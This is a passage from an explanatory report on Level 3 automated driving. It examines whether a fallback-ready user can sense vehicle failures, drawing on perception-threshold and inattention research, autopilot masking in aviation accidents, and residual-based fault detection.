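Unavailability is the share of time for which the part does not work. For example, if λ = 0.00001 per hour and T = 1,000 hours, the formula gives 0.00001 × 1,000 / 2 = 0.005, so the part is out of action for about half a per cent of the time. Without the straight-line approximation, the answer is 0.00498. Just before a check, the probability that the part has failed is close to 1 per cent.

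If the same failure were evident and an operator repaired it within ten hours, the unavailability would be about λ × 10, or 0.0001. The part would be just as likely to fail, but it would be out of action for only a fiftieth as long.

The formula also applies roughly to the heavy steering, if T is the time between periods of manual steering. Suppose the steering loses half its assistance at the same rate of 0.00001 per hour. If the user drives again after every hour of automation and notices the heavy wheel then, the mean probability that the car is running with an undetected steering fault is 0.000005. If nobody steers by hand between services 1,000 hours apart, it is 0.005. Such a fault therefore stays hidden only briefly when a Level 3 user automates a short stretch of motorway. The greater danger for that user is a fault that can cause a crash within the same hour.

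These calculations assume that checks are perfect and that the need for a part is unrelated to its failure. Both assumptions can be too optimistic. A mechanic may miss a fault, and the cold that disables a sensor may also put ice on the road, so the car most needs the sensor when the sensor is likely to have failed.

In these terms, the missing mirror glass in J3016 is a hidden failure, harmless until the user has to drive. A reliability engineer would want a person or a system to check the mirror before the handover.

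Like the fire extinguisher, a fallback-ready user does nothing until needed, so a user who has fallen asleep is a hidden failure of the fallback. Without a check, the failure could stay hidden until the next request to intervene or until a tyre bursts. A camera that reliably detects closed eyes and sounds an alarm could cut that time to a few seconds.

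## Which vehicle failures a person who is not driving can sense

A fallback-ready user may miss a fault even when a camera has confirmed that they are awake. A user watching a film, for example, can notice a burst tyre only if it changes how the car moves, sounds or smells enough for them to sense it. Their attention then has to shift from the film to the change, and they have to recognise it as a fault in the car.

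A user who is not driving can miss a vehicle failure for several reasons. A brake fluid leak may change nothing that a person could feel. A gentle drift may move the car too slowly for the inner ear to detect. A user absorbed in a game may miss a knock they would otherwise hear, and a user who does hear it may blame a pothole.

Researchers normally time a takeover from the request to intervene. For a flat tyre or broken steering that triggers no request, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on human performance in automated driving, suggests timing it from the "(perceivable) failure signal". This requires knowing when a failure becomes perceivable and to whom.

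### What each fault does to the car

Carmakers and parts makers describe broken suspension parts, one of J3016's examples, in recall reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-657* covers a front lower control arm, which helps hold a front wheel in position. The arm may fracture while the car is moving and cause the driver to lose control of the steering. The company answered "None" when asked what warning can occur. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-063* contains the same answer for a control arm that could let a front wheel disconnect from the suspension. Both answers appear to mean that there is no sign of the fault beforehand, but the break itself could still be violent enough for anyone in the car to feel.

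Some failures can be heard or felt before the part breaks. RepairPal's *Suspension & Steering* describes lock nuts that may break and let a front axle separate from its strut, which can pull the car to that side. Most drivers would notice nothing beforehand, but some might hear a clunk or feel the floor vibrate, and someone watching a film could feel that vibration too. In *Federal-mogul Corporation*, a notice about 22,689 replacement control arms, a worn ball joint can cause "noise and/or separation", so only some owners would hear it first. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21E-100*, an inner tie rod may detach without warning. The only early sign it mentions is looseness that an installer may feel before fitting the part.

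The table lists the cues from seven kinds of failure, assuming that the ADS does not hide them by steering or braking to compensate. The entries for blow-outs and broken links draw on SAE International's examples and the recall notices. The rest are mostly inferred from how the parts work.

| Failure | Main cues | Onset | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front tyre blow-out | Bang, strong pull to one side, rumble | Sudden | Cues remain | Cues remain |
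| Slow tyre leak | Slight pull, vaguer steering, late rumble | Minutes to weeks | Early cues mostly lost | Slight drift lost |
| Broken tie rod or suspension arm | Clunk, swerve, change in ride height | Sudden, sometimes after knocking | Swerve and clunk remain, looseness in the steering lost | Swerve and clunk remain |
| Dragging brake | Slight pull, hot smell, sluggishness | Minutes | Tug on the wheel lost, smell remains | Drift lost, smell remains |
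| Loose wheel | Knocking and wobble, then a lurch if it comes off | Minutes to hours, then sudden | Wobble in the steering lost, shaking seat remains | Cues mostly remain |
| Smoke | Smell, haze | Seconds to minutes | Cues remain | Smell remains, smoke outside the car lost |
| Loss of power | Slowing, change in engine sound | Sudden or gradual | Cues remain | Abrupt slowing remains, gradual slowing mostly lost |

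Several of these failures start subtly and later become violent. A leaking tyre may eventually burst, and a loose wheel may come off. A driver may notice the early stage through the steering wheel, while the film-watcher may notice only the late stage, with less time to act. Some effects also depend on what the car is doing. When a rear control arm breaks, the car may sit differently, become less stable at the back and brake less well, according to another RepairPal notice. The user might feel the back sag at once, but could not feel the weaker braking until the ADS braked.

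### How small a movement people can feel

Each inner ear has two otolith organs, which sense acceleration in a straight line, and three semicircular canals, which sense rotation. Driving straight at a steady speed stimulates neither, but a fault that pushes the car sideways stimulates the otoliths if the push is strong enough.

Kingma (2005), in *Thresholds for perception of direction of linear acceleration*, measured how strong an acceleration must be for people to sense its direction. Twenty-eight healthy adults sat strapped to a motorised sled in the dark, with eyes closed and headphones on. A faint continuous vibration masked that of the motor. The sled moved smoothly back and forth, and the participants had to say which way they were going. Kingma raised the peak acceleration by 1 cm/s² at a time until they were right, then lowered it until they were wrong, and repeated this to get six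 thresholds for each person. The median was 8.5 cm/s² for forward and backward movement and 6.5 cm/s² for sideways movement, both less than 1 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. Thresholds varied widely between people, ranging from 3 to 23 cm/s² for sideways movement.

The abstract gives the frequency of the movement as 1 Hz, but the methods section gives 0.1 Hz, or one cycle every ten seconds. The lower figure must be right, because it matches the median speed that Kingma reports, 10.4 cm/s. The peak speed of a sinusoidal movement is its peak acceleration divided by 2πf, where f is the frequency, so at 0.1 Hz, 6.5 cm/s² corresponds to 6.5 / 0.628, or 10.4 cm/s. The movement in the experiment was therefore closer to a slow drift than to a jolt.

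A sudden push is easier to notice than one that builds up. Kingma cites experiments by Gianna and colleagues in which the average threshold for noticing sideways movement was 4.84 cm/s² when the acceleration began abruptly, 12.1 cm/s² when it rose steadily and 16.7 cm/s² when it rose along a curve. A gradual push had to become up to three and a half times as strong before people noticed it. A burst tyre should therefore be easier to feel than a slow leak, even if both eventually pull the car equally hard.

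A drift too gentle to feel can still take a car out of its lane. Reported averages for the speed at which people notice sideways movement range from about 8 to 22 cm/s. If a car eased into a sideways drift of 7 cm/s, a typical passenger with closed eyes would probably not feel it. After ten seconds the car would have moved 70 cm, most of the gap between a centred car and the lane line.

These thresholds were also measured on a smooth sled in a laboratory. Lacquaniti, La Scaleia and Zago (2023), in *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*, explain that the senses have no fixed threshold below which a person perceives nothing. Random disturbances inside and outside the nervous system, such as the jolting of a bus or metro ride, set the limit by making a weak signal hard to distinguish from no signal. A car on a worn motorway also shakes its occupants, so a pull probably has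 to be stronger there than on the sled for them to notice it.

In *Can you feel the difference*, 16 people compared versions of a real car whose acceleration the experimenters could change within a few seconds. They noticed a difference in maximum acceleration of about 0.1 m/s². If the same figure applied to a car losing power, the car could slow at just under that rate without its user feeling it, and be nearly 36 km/h slower after 100 seconds. By then the user might well have noticed the quieter engine or the lorries going past. But the participants were paying attention to the car's acceleration, and a user watching a film would not be.

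People are more sensitive to vibration than to sideways movement. In *Threshold of Perception for Whole-Body Seated Vibration* (2005), four men and two women sat on a rigid seat in a Ford vibration simulator with their eyes closed while noise in their headphones masked other cues. They could feel vibrations of around 0.01 m/s² at frequencies from 2 to 96 Hz, which is less than a sixth of Kingma's median for sideways movement. A user may therefore feel a loose wheel shaking the seat sooner than they feel a brake gently pulling the car aside, although a padded seat and a rough road would both make the shaking harder to feel.

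### When the user's attention is on a screen

The people in these experiments were waiting for the movement and had little else to do. Murphy and Dalton (2016), in *Out of Touch?*, tested how well people notice a touch during a visual task. Sixteen people looked for an X or an N in a ring of six letters that appeared for a tenth of a second. The other letters were all small o's in the easy version and letters such as H, K and M in the hard version. In half the trials, a device taped to one palm vibrated for 20 milliseconds. After naming the letter, participants reported whether they had felt a vibration.

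They correctly reported 91 per cent of the vibrations during the easy task and 88 per cent during the hard one, which is hardly a difference. But they also reported vibrations that had not happened, in 14 per cent of the easy trials without one and 31 per cent of the hard ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, combines these rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

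**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell a vibration from its absence. The average rates give a d′ of 1.34 + 1.08 = 2.42 for the easy task and 1.17 + 0.50 = 1.67 for the hard one. Murphy and Dalton report 2.84 and 1.99, presumably because they calculated d′ for each person before averaging. Either way, sensitivity was about 30 per cent lower during the hard task. When people could ignore the letters, they were right 97 or 98 per cent of the time, so the vibration itself was easy to feel.

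Murphy and Dalton call this effect "inattentional numbness", though people in this experiment mostly became worse at telling whether there had been a touch, rather than simply missing it. The film-watcher might similarly look up and wonder whether the car had really jolted.

People can also miss a touch when they don't expect it. Murphy and Dalton (2023), in *Losing Your Touch?*, had people compare fabrics with the fingers of the left hand. On the eighth trial, six small devices tapped along the right forearm over three and a half seconds. Between 50 and 60 per cent of participants missed weak taps that they noticed later when asked to pay attention. With stronger taps, the figure was 31 per cent. A sequence meant to feel like an insect crawling towards the body was no easier to notice than a random one. The fabric task also used touch, so the result applies less directly to someone watching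 a screen.

Other evidence suggests that touch is hard to ignore. In *Stimulus awareness is associated with secondary somatosensory cortex activation*, people who knew about the touches in advance detected no more of them than people who did not. One explanation is that touch attracts attention so strongly that experimenters can hardly keep people from noticing a clear stimulus over many trials. But a visual task made some participants miss weak touches. None of these experiments pushed the whole body sideways, as a burst tyre does, and they give little reason to think that a user would fail to notice that. They give more reason to worry that a user would miss a moderate thump or a slight shudder.

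A visual task also dulls hearing. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, found in four experiments that a harder letter search made people less sensitive to a tone, even when the tone came in half the trials and they could report it before the letter. The effect is larger when the tone is unexpected. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, Macdonald and Lavie found that 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only 7 did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments where the demanding task was a listening task, so a film's soundtrack may dull hearing less than its picture does.

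Unlike these laboratory sounds, which meant nothing to the listener, a cockpit alarm matters a great deal to a pilot, but pilots can still miss one. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 pilots make two simulated landings, one of them with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can be dangerous near the ground. An alarm sounded during both. All 28 pilots noticed it in the landing without windshear, but 11 of them (39 per cent) neither reported it nor reacted properly in the landing with windshear. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 57.7 per cent of the alarms in the difficult condition. Pilots have also missed alarms in real flight, according to *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, and they were manoeuvring more when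 they did.

It isn't clear whether people miss alarms because the brain loses the sound early or because it processes the sound normally but fails to attend to it. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, missed alarms produced a weaker brain response both about a tenth of a second after the sound, when the brain first processes it, and later, when attention shifts. In *P300 event-related potential as an indicator of inattentional deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues found that only the later response weakened, although participants missed over 31 per cent of the target tones under high load.

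A person watching a film is probably less busy than a pilot landing in windshear, so these miss rates are likely too high for many Level 3 users. Playing a fast video game might be closer to the pilot's workload. But users might miss the thump of a broken suspension arm more often than pilots missed the cockpit alarms, because engineers designed those alarms to be heard.

Carmakers could not easily identify the users who would miss a sign of vehicle failure. Kreitz (2015), in *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness*, found that neither working memory nor skill at the main task predicted who would notice an unexpected sound. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* found that a measure of how strongly vision dominates hearing did predict missed alarms, but the study had only 13 pilots and needs to be repeated.

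### Why people blame the road for a thump

A user may notice a cue and still misunderstand it. Code7700's *What's that loud noise in my headset?* quotes a US investigation of an accident in which a plane landed with its wheels up. The captain heard a "squeal" in the headset, did not recognise it as the landing-gear warning horn, and took the headset off, so he or she missed the spoken warning that followed.

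A user who feels a thump while watching a film has to judge whether it came from a broken part or, much more commonly, from the road. Suppose, for illustration, that one hard thump in 10,000 comes from a broken part and the rest come from the road. Suppose also that 90 per cent of breakages produce a metallic thump, but only 1 per cent of road bumps do. Among 10,000 hard thumps, about 100 metallic ones would come from the road and 0.9 from a breakage. The chance that a metallic thump came from a breakage would then be 0.9 / 100.9, or about 0.9 per cent, so a user who felt one would almost always be right to blame the road.

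Being right that often does not make it safe to go back to the film, because the rare mistake could be fatal. In signal detection theory, sensitivity describes how well a person can tell the two causes apart, and the criterion describes how much evidence they demand before responding. The best criterion depends on how rare the fault is and what each mistake costs:

**β = (P(road) / P(fault)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

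Here P(road) and P(fault) are the proportions of thumps that come from each cause. The user should respond if the thump is at least β times as typical of this kind of fault as of an ordinary bump. If missing a fault is 1,000 times as bad as taking over needlessly, β is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. The odd thump is 90 times as typical of a fault as of a bump, so the user should respond even if they think the road probably caused it. The same is true whenever missing a fault is more than about 111 times as bad as taking over needlessly.

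The next table shows how often an ideal user would respond to a real fault whose cue is less distinctive. The rates are calculated by treating the evidence from faults and from bumps as two normal curves with the same spread. The hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′), where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. In the last row, sensitivity is 30 per cent lower, as in Murphy and Dalton's hard letter task.

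| Situation | d′ | β | Faults the user responds to | Bumps the user responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults as common as bumps, equal costs | 2.0 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| One fault in 10,000 thumps, a miss 1,000 times as costly | 2.0 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| The same, with a demanding visual task | 1.4 | 10 | 17% | 1% |

Rarity alone roughly halves the share of faults that this user responds to, even though they sense the thump as well as before. Distraction then cuts the remaining share by more than half. The two effects are worse together because a distracted user has poorer evidence and so needs a more extreme thump to overcome the same low odds of a fault. Experiments that present a stimulus in half the trials measure the effect of distraction but not the effect of rarity.

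Real users may set their criterion even higher than this, since they have felt thousands of harmless thumps and learned to ignore them. Pilots who have heard many false alarms come to distrust the real ones. Psychologists call this the "cry-wolf effect", and Giraudet and colleagues list it among the usual explanations for missed warnings. Scannella, Causse and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Effects of the audiovisual conflict on auditory early processes* that the rarity of cockpit alarms may also contribute.

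Prior experience seems to help. Dehais and colleagues found that only three of the pilots who first heard the alarm in the calm landing missed it later in the windshear. The first landing may have taught them the sound or made them expect it again. A carmaker could let new users feel a simulated tyre failure, but the benefit might not last through years of uneventful commuting.

The user can also look up before deciding whether to take over. Looking up means missing a few seconds of the film, whereas grabbing the wheel in a curve could cause a crash, so a much weaker cue is enough to justify a look. More evidence may also arrive before the user decides. A burst tyre, for example, keeps pulling after the single jolt that a pothole would cause. In the example of the odd thump, a second thump would raise the chance of a breakage from 0.9 per cent to about 45 per cent if the two were independent.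 On a rough road they would not be independent, because potholes often come in groups.

### The remote fallback-ready user

J3016 also allows a Level 3 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. Earlier editions restricted vehicles built for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but in 2021 SAE International allowed them at Level 3 if a remote fallback-ready user "can be receptive" to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. When either occurs, this person starts driving the vehicle over a wireless link in "(virtually) real time".

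In SAE International's only example of a remote fallback-ready user, the vehicle reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are redirecting traffic, and the ADS sends the user a request to take over. SAE gives no example of a remote user noticing a burst tyre, although the condition requires it.

How easily a user can sense a failure depends on where they are. In J3016, a remote fallback-ready user is one who is not in the driver's seat, and a remote driver may be inside the vehicle, within sight of it or far away. A user in the back seat would feel a burst tyre about as well as the user watching a film, and one standing at the roadside might hear it. A user at a desk in another city would feel nothing, and the thresholds for sensing acceleration or vibration would not apply unless the vehicle transmitted its motion to them.

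A camera and a microphone could transmit some signs of a failure to a remote user. A loud bang over a speaker might attract the user's attention during another task, but a slight tilt of the horizon on a video screen probably would not. To notice the tilt, the user would have to watch the screen for trouble, which is monitoring, and J3016 requires only receptivity.

A moving seat could reproduce a jolt more directly, but a simulator platform in a room soon runs out of space and cannot reproduce a long sideways pull in full. Engineers who build driving simulators therefore use motion-cueing algorithms to convert the vehicle's movement into smaller movements of the platform. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, measured the smallest difference in forward acceleration that people could notice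 with two versions of one such algorithm. They wanted to judge how a new heavy truck drives before it is built, which is only possible if drivers can feel small differences in the simulator. The maker of a remote Level 3 system would need a similar test for faults that includes the delay of the wireless link.

Putting an accelerometer in the vehicle and sounding an alarm at the desk after a hard jolt would be simpler, but the user would then be responding to an alert, so the failure would no longer be evident in J3016's sense. The alarm would not quite be a request to intervene either, because by definition the ADS issues those. The same question applies to a smoke detector, since a user at a desk can't smell a burning brake.

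Designers of a remote system choose which failures can be evident when they choose what the vehicle transmits. They also have to plan for the link failing. If the connection were lost, a user who was looking at the screen would soon notice that it had gone blank. But a desk that relays only jolts and bangs would be as quiet as it is during a smooth trip.

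## How automation hides the faults it corrects

A dragging brake pulls a car gently to one side. If nobody steered against the pull, a user watching a film might eventually notice it. But the ADS steers against it to keep the car in its lane, so the car goes straight and the user feels nothing unusual. The fault can keep growing until the ADS can no longer steer enough to counter it.

Steering can hide only the effects it can cancel, so it doesn't mask the smell of a hot brake or the shaking of a loose wheel. But a good lane-keeping system does remove a sideways pull, which is the main cue in J3016's own examples.

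### A growing pull and a steady car

A simple lane-keeping controller measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane and steers back in proportion. Suppose it turns the steering wheel 20° for every metre of offset. If a fault pulls the car so that it needs 5° of steering to go straight, the controller supplies those 5° only when the car is 25 cm off centre. A stronger pull moves the car further out, so the offset reveals the fault.

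Engineers don't want a car that sits permanently off centre. They therefore add an integral term, which keeps adding steering for as long as any offset remains:

**Steering correction = Kp × offset + Ki × (offset accumulated over time)**

Kp and Ki are fixed numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts. Real controllers also damp the car's movement, but that does not change the result.

Suppose the pull grows slowly, so that the car needs another 1° of steering every minute, and Ki is 30° per minute for each metre of offset. To keep up, the controller has to add 1° per minute, which it does when the offset is 1/30 of a metre, or about 3 cm. In general:

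**Steady offset = growth rate of the pull / Ki**

The car's offset in its lane depends on how fast the pull is growing, not on how strong it has become. After nine minutes the pull is nine times as strong as after one minute, but the car is in the same place in its lane.

The next table shows what happens to this car until the controller reaches its limit, here 10° of correction. In this example, each degree of steering changes the car's sideways acceleration by 0.1 m/s², a plausible figure for motorway speeds. All the numbers are illustrative.

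| Time since the fault began | Steering needed | Steering applied | Distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2° | 2° | 3 cm |
| 5 minutes | 5° | 5° | 3 cm |
| 10 minutes | 10° | 10° | 3 cm |
| 10 minutes 10 seconds | 10.2° | 10° | 31 cm |
| 10 minutes 15 seconds | 10.25° | 10° | 97 cm |

The car holds its position for ten minutes, then drifts over the lane line, about 90 cm from the side of a centred car, in roughly 15 seconds. The user may not feel even this drift, because the uncorrected part of the pull is only about 2.5 cm/s² when the car reaches the line. Kingma's typical participant needed 6.5 cm/s² to sense the direction of a sideways movement.

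An ADS might instead switch itself off when it reaches the limit. The full 1 m/s² pull would then act on the car at once. The user would certainly feel it, but the car would reach the lane line in about 1.3 seconds, too soon for the user to respond. If the ADS held its correction at the limit, the user would have more time but might not feel anything.

The same thing can happen at an ordinary handover. A Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks for control. If it was applying 8° of steering correction at that moment, the user takes over a car that suddenly pulls to one side, and may not have known that anything was wrong.

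### The faulty brake caliper at Level 3

In J3016's brake caliper examples, the driver corrects the pull at Level 2, while the Level 4 ADS corrects it and then brings the car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 ADS would probably only correct the pull. SAE International defines sideways control of the vehicle to include detecting its position relative to the lane boundaries and steering or braking individual wheels to keep it there, so any ADS has to correct the pull. But an ADS only has to recognise that the vehicle is faulty from Level 4 up. At Level 3, as at Levels 1 and 2, J3016 assumes that a receptive human will notice the fault.

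This assumption is reasonable at Level 2, where the driver is watching the lane and may have a hand on the wheel. At Level 3, the ADS corrects the drift that the user was supposed to notice, and it is not required to diagnose the cause. The better it steers, the less evident the failure becomes. While the fault stays small, the ADS can correct the pull without any loss in its driving, so the user does not yet need to act. But a growing fault uses up the steering capacity the ADS would need for a sharp bend or a gust of wind, and the user cannot tell how much is left.

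A slow tyre leak is harder to notice than the caliper, because it pulls the car steadily and the controller's integral term has time to build up and correct for it. The caliper pulls the car only when the brakes are on. The integral term would lag behind each brief pull, so the user might feel a small twitch every time the car slowed down.

### Two autopilots that reached their limits

Aircraft accidents show that this can happen even to trained crews who are supposed to be watching. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine stopped responding to the throttle. The uneven thrust turned the plane to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which would have countered the turn directly. It could only roll the plane with surfaces on the wings, so it turned the control wheel to the left.

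The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed. The control wheel was turned about 7° to the left before the engine flamed out and about 20° some 25 seconds afterwards. Just over a minute after the flame-out it reached 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply. Until then the plane had kept its altitude and banked only about 3° to the left. It now began to roll to the right. After 50 seconds it had banked 23° to the right, and 17 seconds later it had banked 64°. The captain switched off the autopilot at about this point, lost control, and did not stabilise the plane until it had fallen to about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

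The crew knew they had an engine problem but missed the autopilot's growing correction. The captain was watching the airspeed fall, and the plane's heading had changed by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. Apart from the airspeed, only the tilted control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. Pilots do not normally include the wheel in their instrument scan, and the captain's hands were not on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

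Masking explains only the first part of the accident. Once the wheel had reached its limit, the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator, showed the plane rolling for most of a minute. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. A Level 3 user could not be blamed in the same way, because the role does not include watching the instruments.

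In the second accident, on 9 January 1997, the autopilot disconnected after a thin, rough layer of ice formed on a Comair turboprop descending towards Detroit. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), the pilots may have been unable to see the ice, which worsened the plane's performance over about five minutes. During a left turn, the plane began to roll further left than the autopilot had commanded, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to counter the roll. The wheel moved no more than 10° until about eight seconds before the plane went out of control.

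The autopilot disconnected automatically after the bank passed 45°, according to *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The autopilot's correction stopped at once, and the plane rolled almost upside down before the pilots had their hands on the controls. All 29 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed how much force they needed to hold the turn. With the autopilot on, lightly gripping the wheel would have made them more likely to notice it moving the wrong way, but they would not have felt the force build up. In a similar incident, the crew of Westair flight 7233 felt their plane shudder, switched off the autopilot themselves and recovered after several rolls. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Westair crew also said they had turned on the wing de-icing equipment.

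Comair had already warned pilots in its manuals that the autopilot could mask changes in handling, but it banned autopilot use only in icing from unusually large droplets. The NTSB wanted pilots of all turboprop airliners to fly by hand whenever they turned on the anti-ice systems. It also asked for a warning when a plane first banks further than its autopilot is allowed to command. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA's failures over certification standards, de-icing procedures and minimum speeds, and did not mention masking.

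Manual driving, the equivalent of flying by hand, would defeat the purpose of a Level 3 car, so only the proposed warning carries over from aviation. In a car, the ADS would issue a request to intervene when it was using an unusual share of its available steering.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argued that the automation in accidents like these was badly designed because it worked well only in normal conditions and told the crew too little about what it was doing. He disagreed with the many people who had concluded that pilots had too much automation.

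He asked readers to imagine one captain who hands control to an autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. Both captains have stopped flying the plane. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, and the captain would start to wonder why. The autopilot makes the same correction without alerting the crew.

Norman supported this with a crew's report of a fuel leak. The autopilot had compensated for the growing imbalance between the wings. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading that he did not yet understand. That made the captain look around the cockpit, where he saw that the wheel was "cocked to the right". When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the plane started to roll. By then it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

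All three crew members could have seen the wheel turn earlier, but none of them noticed it. In an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the original report. A cue is not evident in any useful sense if someone who has studied the same case can still miss it.

Norman described a 1979 landing accident on Cape Cod, in which the captain was flying by hand, to show that automation was not essential to the problem. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway. The case also weakens the thought experiment somewhat, since it shows that a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot. Norman proposed to test the two scenarios in a formal experiment, but the paper's argument rests on the cases. He also describes the China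 Airlines crew as unaware of the developing problem, whereas the NTSB found that they knew about the engine trouble but missed its effect on control.

The paper explains that feedback is missing because the automation works without it. A designer who has to keep a plane level has finished the job when the plane stays level. Adding an alarm to every instrument would not solve the problem, because crews come to find alarms irritating and unreliable. Norman wanted feedback closer to the ordinary conversation of a good crew, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He therefore argued that automation had to become either less capable or more capable, because the middle level caused the most trouble.

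In a later essay, Norman applied the argument to automated cars that need a trained driver ready to take over, and said that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". Level 3 fits that description, but continual feedback suits its users less well than it suits pilots, because constant comments on the steering would defeat the purpose of letting the user watch a film. Feedback given only when something was wrong would be an alert, though a very useful one.

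### The correction as evidence of a fault

An automated system that hides a fault from a person also records it. In the lane-keeping example, the car's position shows almost no sign of the fault for ten minutes, while the steering correction grows from zero to 10°. Software could compare the ADS's record of how far it has turned the wheel with the steering a healthy car would need, and detect the fault long before the user felt anything.

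Engineers call the difference between what they measure and what a model of the healthy system predicts a residual:

**Residual = steering applied − steering predicted for a healthy car**

The prediction must account for the car's speed and the curve of the road. The residual then stays near zero in a car without faults, except for the effects of model errors and disturbances such as crosswinds and roads that slope sideways. The software reports a fault when the residual exceeds a threshold.

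A lower threshold detects the fault earlier but causes more false alarms. Suppose the software averages the residual over each minute, and in a healthy car this average is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1°. The table applies three thresholds to the same growing pull. The average lags half a minute behind the fault, and a pull in either direction can trigger an alarm.

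| Threshold | Fault detected after | Time left before the steering limit | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 3.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 6 hours |
| 4° | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 260 hours |
| 5° | 5.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 29,000 hours |

A threshold of 5° looks far better than one of 3°, since it gives only two minutes less warning. If real faults of this kind occurred once in 100,000 hours, a 5° threshold would still produce more than three false alarms for each real one, compared with about 380 at 4°. These figures are optimistic because a steady crosswind or a long sloping stretch of road can push the residual in one direction for many minutes, which makes large values more common than a normal curve predicts.

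Comparing several residuals can help identify the cause. A dragging brake makes the car need more power than expected, and a soft tyre changes the speed at which its wheel turns, while a crosswind does neither. If every car on a stretch of road needs the same correction, the road or the wind is the likely cause.

Norman accepted that it would be easy to write a program to watch for one particular kind of compensation. He thought the hard part was detecting the next failure, in a different system, that nobody had planned for. This objection still applies to residuals, because each one reveals only faults that disturb the quantity it tracks.

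The monitor must also measure the correction accurately. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The right thrust lever had stuck, and the automatic throttle compensated by pulling the left one further back, which left the engines pushing unequally. The plane had a monitor meant to switch off the automatic throttle in such a case. One of its inputs was the angle of the spoilers, panels on the wings that help to roll the plane. According to the investigators' findings in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, this input read too low, so the monitor acted late and the imbalance grew. AINonline's *SJ 182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that the plane rolled more than 45° to the left after the autopilot disengaged, and that the maintenance logs since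 2013 showed 65 unresolved problems with the automatic throttle.

### Detecting tyre, wheel and suspension faults

Tyre pressure monitoring is the most familiar automatic check on a mechanical part of the car. A direct system has a pressure sensor in each wheel that sends readings by radio. It does not depend on how the car moves, so it can detect a slow leak however well the ADS steers.

An indirect system infers the pressure from the wheel-speed sensors that the anti-lock brakes already use. A soft tyre has a slightly smaller rolling radius, so its wheel has to turn faster to cover the same distance. The software can compare the wheels diagonally:

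**Residual = (front left + rear right) / (front right + rear left) − 1**

An indirect tyre-pressure monitor can compare the combined speeds of the two diagonal pairs of wheels, and the residual is the percentage difference between them. On a bend the outer wheels turn faster, but each pair contains one outer and one inner wheel, so most of the effect cancels. If the front left tyre loses pressure and its wheel turns 0.4 per cent faster, the residual rises to 0.2 per cent. If all four tyres lose pressure equally, as they may over a winter, the residual stays at zero, so some indirect systems also analyse each tyre's vibration, which changes with its pressure. An indirect system also needs a baseline for normal pressure, and a driver who resets it while a tyre is soft sets the wrong one.

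Either kind may do little more than light a warning lamp, which a user watching a film has no duty to look at. In a Level 3 car, the signal needs to reach the ADS, which can then slow the car and issue a request to intervene.

Wheel-speed signals can also reveal a loose wheel, because its wobble adds a small regular variation to the speed. Suspension faults are harder to detect. A worn joint may slightly change how the car responds to steering or how a wheel bounces after a bump, but so can a heavy load, new tyres or a rough surface. An accelerometer near each wheel would give a clearer signal than one in the middle of the car, but would add parts that can fail.

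Any error rate for such a detector depends heavily on how its makers tested it. Engineers can stage faults by letting air out of a tyre or loosening a wheel, but only a limited number. If a detector caught all 30 faults in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of driving without any. Staged faults may also be easier to detect than real ones, which can develop gradually while the software adjusts its baseline.

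Some failures give no measurable warning. A suspension arm with a growing crack can hold the wheel in exactly the right position until it breaks. Until then, the ADS has nothing to correct and no residual to measure, and the user can't feel anything wrong.

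## Experiments on noticing and taking over without an alert

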